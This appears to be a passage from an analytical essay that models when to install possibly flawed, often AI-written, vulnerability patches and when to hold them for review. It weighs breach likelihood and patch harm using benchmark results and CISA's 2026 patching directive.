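DeepDiff also can't detect a patch that is too narrow, such as the web server patch that refused only names of 300 characters or more. Slightly shorter names that still overflow the memory can crash the old program, so DeepDiff discards them in step 3. Valid names don't reveal the flaw either, because both versions handle them the same way. Catching such a patch requires more attack inputs, like the ones Shen and colleagues generated for *PatchBench*.

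The 64% and 79% may also be too high for model-written patches. Deliberately damaged fixes are already in the right place, whereas models often patch the wrong function. Sarker and Lahiri also tested only flaws that developers had fixed with a few changes inside one function. Newer models might be better than Opus 4.6 at finding revealing inputs, but nobody has published that comparison for this test set.

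### The patches that survive a check

An owner who runs a check installs only the patches that pass it, so the share of clean fixes among those is what the owner should compare with q*. Bayes' rule gives that share. If q is the share of clean fixes before the check, s the catch rate and a the false-alarm rate, the share afterwards is

q(1 - a) / (q(1 - a) + (1 - q)(1 - s))

Out of 100 patches, half of them good, DeepDiff would stop 32 of the bad ones and 9 of the good ones. That would leave 41 good patches and 18 bad ones, so 69% of the patches that pass would be good. For the version that only reads the code, the figure is 79%. If each version wrongly flagged only 10% of good patches, these shares would be 71% and 81%. Fewer false alarms would therefore barely raise the share of good patches among those that pass, but would let more good patches through without delay.

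The table applies the same calculation to other settings of DeepDiff and to the students, counting only the patches they called correct as passing.

| Check | Bad patches stopped | Good patches stopped | Share of all patches that pass | Clean fixes among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Students | 91% | 78% | 16% | 71% |
| DeepDiff | 64% | 18% | 59% | 69% |
| DeepDiff, requiring clear evidence of a visible change | 62% | 13% | 63% | 70% |
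| Model only reads the code | 79% | 19% | 51% | 79% |
| Same, requiring at least 12 predicted differences | 16% | 0% | 92% | 54% |

The patches that pass student review are about as good as those that pass DeepDiff, but DeepDiff passes almost four times as many. If the required correctness rate is 60%, an unchecked patch from this source should wait for review, while one that has passed DeepDiff can go live.

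For an ordinary flaw, the earlier estimate of q was 60% to 80% after the PoC and the project's tests. The version that only reads the code would raise the share of clean fixes from 70% to 90%. But if half of the bad patches leave the flaw open and otherwise behave normally, it would miss that half and raise the share to only 76%. Neither figure reaches the 93% or more that the firewalled server needed when review was free.

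Retrying after a failure can undermine a check. Suppose a tool can't fix a particular flaw, and each of its wrong patches has a 64% chance of being caught. If it keeps writing patches until one passes, and the chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that a wrong patch gets through within five attempts. Opus 5.5 failed all four attempts on 52 of the 250 *CWE-bench* tasks, so such flaws are common enough to matter. An owner should limit the number of attempts and be more suspicious of a patch that passed on the fifth attempt than of one that passed on the first.

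*Using ML filters to help automated vulnerability repairs* (2025) proposes screening candidate patches with a fast machine-learning model before running slower tests, so that a repair tool can try more candidates. It warns that unreliable predictions can hardly replace the tests.

### Review first, patch first or check first

A team can also apply the patch immediately and review it afterwards, or use an automatic check to decide which patches have to wait. Suppose 70% of patches are clean fixes. Half of the bad ones break a feature and cost $60,000 each. The other half leave the flaw open and cost $40,000 each in false assurance if the review misses them. H then averages $50,000, as before.

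Review takes 14 days and catches half of the patches that break a feature and half of those that leave the flaw open. The automatic check takes a few minutes and flags 64% of the patches that break a feature, none of those that leave the flaw open, and 18% of the good ones. Flagged patches wait for review, and reviewers judge them all correctly because they have the revealing input. The rest go live at once and get a review later, but a broken feature does all its damage before that review is finished. Every patch eventually gets a review, so the cost of reviewing doesn't affect the comparison.

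| Order of work | Average cost, exposed server | Average cost behind the firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Review, then patch | $107,500 | $9,500 |
| Patch, then review | $27,000 | $12,300 |
| Check automatically, then patch | $43,440 | $6,984 |

On the exposed server, patching first is cheapest, and adding the automatic check raises the cost. More than half of the flagged patches are good, and holding any patch for two weeks costs $100,000 in exposure, more than a broken feature would. If someone could resolve each flag within a day, including replacing the bad patches, checking first would cost about $23,000 and become the best choice. An automatic check on a system under attack is therefore useful only if someone can resolve its flags quickly.

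Behind the firewall, checking first is the cheapest of the three options. Running the check and then reviewing every patch before installation would cost slightly less, $6,620, because the check helps the reviewers and two more weeks of exposure add little cost.

A review planned for after deployment may also never happen. When a patch is waiting for approval, the people who need it will chase the reviewer, but nobody has to chase a review of a patch that is already running. Without the later review, patching first costs an average of $3,000 more on either server. On the exposed server, it would still be much cheaper than waiting, but behind the firewall it was already the most expensive option.

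## How exploit likelihood and system criticality move the threshold

The exposed server and the firewalled server have the same breach loss B and the same bad-patch harm H. They get different answers only because p, the chance of a breach during the review, is different. Real systems differ in all three. Dividing the top and bottom of the basic formula, q* = H/(H + pB), by H gives

q* = 1/(1 + pB/H)

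The threshold depends on the two costs only through their ratio, B/H. An owner who can't estimate either cost may still be able to say roughly how many times worse a breach would be than a bad patch. The table shows the required correctness rate, assuming that review is free and perfect and that bad patches leave the flaw open.

| Chance of a breach during review | B/H = 100 | B/H = 10 | B/H = 1 | B/H = 0.1 |
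|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 2% | 17% | 67% | 95% |

Making a breach ten times as harmful has the same effect as making it ten times as likely, except in the last row, where the step to 50% is smaller. If half the bad patches close the flaw but break something else, the entries of 91% and above hardly change, 67% becomes 60%, 50% becomes 33%, and the rest become zero.

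For an ordinary, well-diagnosed flaw, the benchmarks suggested that a patch that passes the usual tests has a 60% to 80% chance of being clean. A patch with a 60% chance should go live at once if the exposure loss is more than two-thirds of H, and one with an 80% chance if the loss is more than a quarter of H. Of the sixteen combinations in the table, five have losses above both limits, so the owner should patch now, and ten have losses below both, so the patch should wait. The choice depends on the patch's true chance of being clean in only one combination, where the loss falls between the limits.

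### When a system is critical in both ways

On a critical system, a breach and an outage would usually both be very expensive. If both cost ten times as much as on another system, B/H and q* are the same for the two systems, so criticality alone doesn't settle how carefully to patch.

The amount at stake is ten times larger, though, which matters when review costs money. Suppose a perfect review costs $5,000, B/H is 40 and p is 0.1%. If review were free, q* would be 96% regardless of the amount at stake.

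| Breach loss | Bad-patch harm | q* when review costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $5,000 | 0% |
| $2,000,000 | $50,000 | 87% |
| $20,000,000 | $500,000 | 95% |

A review is never worthwhile on the smallest system, because it costs as much as the damage from the bad patch it might prevent. The cost of a review hardly affects the decision on the largest system. Higher stakes are therefore a good reason to pay for better reviewers and tests, but they don't by themselves favour waiting over patching.

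### Three invented systems

The first system is the exposed server from earlier, except that attackers are now using the flaw and the chance of a breach during a 14-day review is 30%. The second is a staff tool for booking meeting rooms, which outsiders can't reach. The third sends drug orders to every ward of a hospital. A breach there would be serious, but a faulty patch could stop orders to all the wards at once, so the hospital puts H above B.

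| System | p | Breach loss | Bad-patch harm | Exposure loss | q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server under attack | 30% | $2,000,000 | $50,000 | $600,000 | 8% |
| Room-booking tool | 0.05% | $200,000 | $2,000 | $100 | 95% |
| Drug-order system | 5% | $4,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $200,000 | 96% |

Almost any patch is good enough for the server if the alternative is a two-week wait, but a shorter wait for review can be worthwhile. At this attack rate, about 2.5% a day, a patch with a 70% chance of being clean should still wait for a perfect review if the review takes less than about ten hours. A two-hour wait costs about $4,200 in exposure, while installing the patch unread costs about $16,300 on average. The server's owner should therefore skip the approval queue but have a colleague who is free now read the patch first.

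The booking tool has the highest B/H of the three, and its q* is high only because a breach is so unlikely. Installing a 70% patch immediately costs $630 on average, and waiting costs $100 plus the cost of the review, so a perfect review is worth up to $530. The owner could reasonably adopt either option as a standing policy. B is the estimate to check, because if an attacker could get from the booking tool to the payroll, a breach might cost $2,000,000, and q* would fall to 67%.

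The drug-order system has nearly the same q* as the booking tool, but a mistake there could cost millions. Installing a patch with an 80% chance of being correct without review would be worthwhile only if the chance of a breach exceeded 31%. Reducing H may be easier than finding a better patch. If testing the patch on a spare copy of the system first cuts H to $500,000, q* falls from 96% to 71%.

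This does not apply to hospital computers in general. Evidence from real incidents indicates that a typical successful attack disrupts a hospital for far longer than a typical bad update does. For an office system where a breach would cost $10,000,000 and a bad patch $100,000, the same 5% chance of a breach gives a q* of 17%. The hospital has to estimate B and H for each system because it has both kinds.

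### Putting the FLAWED rates into the model

1Password's FLAWED results separate two kinds of bad patch: 20.1% of all patches closed the flaw but broke some behaviour, and 53.9% failed, meaning that they left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. Let F be the average cost of the broken behaviour, and suppose for now that every failed patch leaves the flaw open and does no other harm. Then

cost of patching now = 0.201F + 0.539x

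cost of waiting = x

Patching now is cheaper when 0.461x is more than 0.201F, or when the exposure loss x is more than about 0.44 times F, the cost of broken behaviour. If F is $50,000, x has to be above $21,800, which is equivalent to a 1.1% chance of a $2,000,000 breach during the review. The threshold is this low because 46% of the patches closed the flaw, including some that also broke something.

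Some of the failed patches closed the original flaw but added a new one, which changes the 0.44 multiple slightly. If 4.5% of all patches did this, the multiple would be 0.40, not counting any harm from the new flaws.

The quality of the bug report matters more. If bad patches split between broken behaviour and failure in the same proportions as before, the multiple is 0.38 with correct guidance, where the clean-fix rate is 31%, and 0.61 with incorrect guidance, where it is 15%.

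The condition gets much stricter when failed patches do harm of their own. If each one costs L on average, patching now pays only when

x > 0.44F + 1.17L

so a dollar of L raises the bar almost three times as much as a dollar of F. The table keeps F at $50,000 and B at $2,000,000.

| Harm from each failed patch (L) | Exposure loss needed | Chance of a breach needed |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $21,800 | 1.1% |
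| $10,000 | $33,500 | 1.7% |
| $50,000 | $80,300 | 4.0% |
| $200,000 | $255,600 | 12.8% |

The exposed server, with a 5% chance of a breach, should get the patch immediately in the first three rows but not in the last.

Much of L is likely to be false assurance, and that grows with the attack rate. Suppose a failed patch hides the flaw for some number of days after the review would have ended. Patching now then leaves the server open for 53.9% of the review time plus those extra days, on average, while waiting leaves it open for the review time. The two are equal when the extra time is about 86% of the length of the review, or 12 days for a 14-day review. Beyond that, patching now increases the average exposure as well as risking broken behaviour, and a higher attack rate only makes it worse. (This breaks down when a breach is nearly certain anyway, because extra days then add little risk.)

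A better model leaves much more time to catch a bad patch. About 16% of the Codex patches in *PatchBench* that stopped the proof of concept still let the program crash on a related input. At that failure rate, a mistake could stay hidden for more than ten weeks past the end of a 14-day review before patching first increased the average exposure. Keeping the ticket open therefore matters most when patches fail often, and an owner who can't be sure anyone will recheck a patch shouldn't apply FLAWED-quality fixes unread.

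### CISA's deadlines

The US government has a rule that sorts patches by risk, though it starts from a different question. In Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on 10 June, the agency tells federal civilian agencies how quickly they must fix flaws. They have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the urgency on four factors:

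- whether the public can reach the system
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities
- whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack
- whether a successful attack gives partial or total control

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all sixteen combinations, which fit into a smaller table. An asterisk means the agency must also check the system for signs of a break-in.

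| System and attack | Not in catalogue, partial control | Not in catalogue, total control | In catalogue, partial control | In catalogue, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not public, not automatable | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not public, automatable | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days* |
| Public, not automatable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days* |
| Public, automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days* |

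The first three factors are all evidence about p. Technical impact is part of B, because an attacker with total control can do more damage, but it doesn't account for what the machine is used for. System criticality, in the usual sense, isn't one of the factors, so a public website that shows the canteen menu and one that pays out benefits get the same deadline for the same flaw.

According to the law firm Wiley Rein's note *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the implementation guidance makes installing the available patch the default, and agencies should contact CISA about special cases where a specific patch would cause severe difficulty. The guidance doesn't specify how much expected damage would justify a delay.

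CISA (2022) temporarily removed a Windows flaw from its catalogue because Microsoft's update of 10 May 2022, which fixed the flaw, could cause login failures when installed on domain controllers, the servers that check users' identities for a whole network. CISA told organisations to keep updating their other Windows machines, which the problem didn't affect. The flaw and the patch were the same on every machine, but H was high only on domain controllers.

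The Record's *CISA orders federal agencies to patch Windows bug* reports that CISA returned the flaw to its catalogue in July, with a deadline of July 22 and instructions for updating without an outage. The catalogue entry, as reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2022-26925* (2026), still warns that, without extra configuration, the update breaks smart-card logins on domain controllers.

That removal followed a rule in the FAQ of CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that 26-04 replaced. The rule says that an entry comes off the list only if the vendor's update causes a "significant unforeseen issue with greater impact than the vulnerability itself". Read literally, this compares H with B and leaves out p. Suppose an update is certain to do a tenth as much damage as a breach, and a breach has a 1% chance of happening before the vendor corrects the update. Installing it then does ten times as much harm on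 average as waiting, yet the flaw would stay on the list. CISA may have meant "impact" to include likelihood, in which case the rule is close to the model's.

The older directive also let agencies isolate systems that couldn't be patched or remove them from the network. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that deadlines under the new directive change with the facts, for example when an agency takes a system off the internet. Doing so extends the deadline from 3 days to 60 for a flaw outside the catalogue that allows an automated attack and total control. If such a flaw is in the catalogue, the deadline stays at 3 days.

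### Deadlines and approval

The outcomes in CISA's table are all deadlines and don't specify who approves a patch. According to Inside Privacy, agencies must define clear roles and responsibilities in their own policies. One agency could spend the three days allowed getting four signatures, another could install every vendor update automatically, and both would comply.

The directive caps the time available for review. If the owner of the server under attack cut the review from 14 days to 3, the chance of a breach would fall from 30% to about 7%, and the threshold q* would rise from 8% to 25%. A patch with a 70% chance of working would still be above the threshold, so it should go live at once if the review would take the full three days.

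The deadlines also vary much less than the risks do. A flaw with a three-day deadline would carry the same total risk as one with a 60-day deadline if it were 20 times as dangerous per day. In the earlier example, though, a flaw that attackers were sure to exploit was 500 times as likely to lead to a breach as an average one. An agency therefore gains most by beating the shortest deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, reminds providers that the deadlines are maximums and that providers should act much faster.

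Official patching deadlines can be loose. Fixes for the exploited PHP flaws came out on October 21, and on October 27 DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had two more days. An agency that used all the time allowed would have left its servers exposed for eight days after the fixes came out.

For the most urgent flaws, the guidance deliberately delays the patch. Inside Privacy says agencies should collect evidence of a possible break-in before installing the fix, and do both within 24 hours of the flaw's entry in the catalogue. On the server under attack, a full day's delay costs about $50,000 in exposure, as much as the average bad patch. The delay may be worth that if restarting the machine would erase the evidence, but an agency that can copy the memory in an hour should do so and then patch.

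For most agencies, such emergencies should be rare. Tenable, which sells vulnerability management tools, reports that CISA tested the scheme at one large agency and found that 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, while over 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Wiley Rein still calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worries that other organisations will mistake them for a general patching schedule.

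The directive barely addresses machine-written patches for newly found flaws. Its deadlines apply to flaws with a CVE number, and Wiley Rein points out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch available. If an agency's own AI tool finds a flaw in the agency's code and writes a fix, the agency has to estimate p, B and H itself.

### When p could be ten times higher or lower

Even the yes-or-no inputs to CISA's table are often missing. According to the directive, CISA publishes its answers on exploitation, automation and impact for every CVE number. But Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, puts the coverage of such ratings at 45.8%. His company, VulnCheck, sells ratings that fill the gap. When answers are missing, FedRAMP tells cloud providers to assume an attack is automatable unless they have evidence that it isn't.

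A catalogue listing is also weaker evidence than it sounds. In *KEVology*, Beardsley, who formerly headed the CISA section that ran the catalogue, found that only 483 of its 1,488 flaws (32%) would let an attacker break in directly over a network, with no login and no action by the victim, and gain extensive control. The others include browser flaws that work only if somebody visits a malicious page. On a server where nobody browses the web, such a flaw can have a very low p despite being in the catalogue.

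So an owner will often know p only to within a factor of ten. Whether that matters depends on where the range lies. If B/H is 1 and p is between 0.1% and 1%, q* is between 99% and 99.9%, and no current tool is reliable enough to meet even the lower figure. If B/H is 100 and p is between 10% and 50%, q* is below 10% throughout. In both cases, the owner doesn't need to refine the estimate further.

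The decision is harder when the range of plausible values for p includes the break-even point. Suppose a server has the usual costs and its patch has a 70% chance of being clean. The owner's best guess for p is 1%, but the true value could be ten times higher or lower.

| True value of p | q* | Cost of patching now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | $15,600 | $2,000 |
| 1% | 71% | $21,000 | $20,000 |
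| 10% | 20% | $75,000 | $200,000 |

Under the best guess for p, waiting is only slightly better than patching now. However, patching now wastes $13,600 if p is really 0.1%, while waiting wastes $125,000 if p is really 10%. If the three values are equally likely, the average p is 3.7%, q* is 40%, and patching now costs $37,200 on average against $74,000 for waiting. Patching now still costs less on average if the probability is spread evenly across the whole range on a logarithmic scale, which gives an average p of about 2.1% and a q* of 54%.

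This gives some support to FedRAMP's rule of assuming the worst about automation, because the high values of p dominate the average. The support is weaker where a bad patch could do great damage, because H can be just as uncertain. Suppose H is equally likely to be $5,000, $50,000 or $500,000, independently of p. Its average is $185,000, which is 3.7 times the middle value, the same ratio as for p. The two corrections cancel, and q* returns to 71%. An owner who allows for an unexpectedly bad attack but uses a typical outage for H will therefore patch too readily.

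Checking a few facts before patching can remove some of the uncertainty. For the server in the table, knowing which value of p was right would save about $4,900 on average, because the owner could hold the patch in the two less dangerous cases. An hour's delay costs only about $230 in exposure and gives the owner enough time to find out whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether the attack needs a login and whether anyone has reported attacks. The owner can also look up the flaw's EPSS score if one has been published.

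If the answer is still unclear after an hour, the owner can begin the review and decide in advance what would end it early. The owner can keep the finished patch ready during the review and have it go live if attacks begin. The release of a ready-made attack tool, or a matching request in the server's own logs, would be a better trigger than a listing in CISA's catalogue. The listing may come too late, since Beardsley found that such tools often appear days, weeks or even years before it. The patch should then install automatically, without waiting for anyone's approval.
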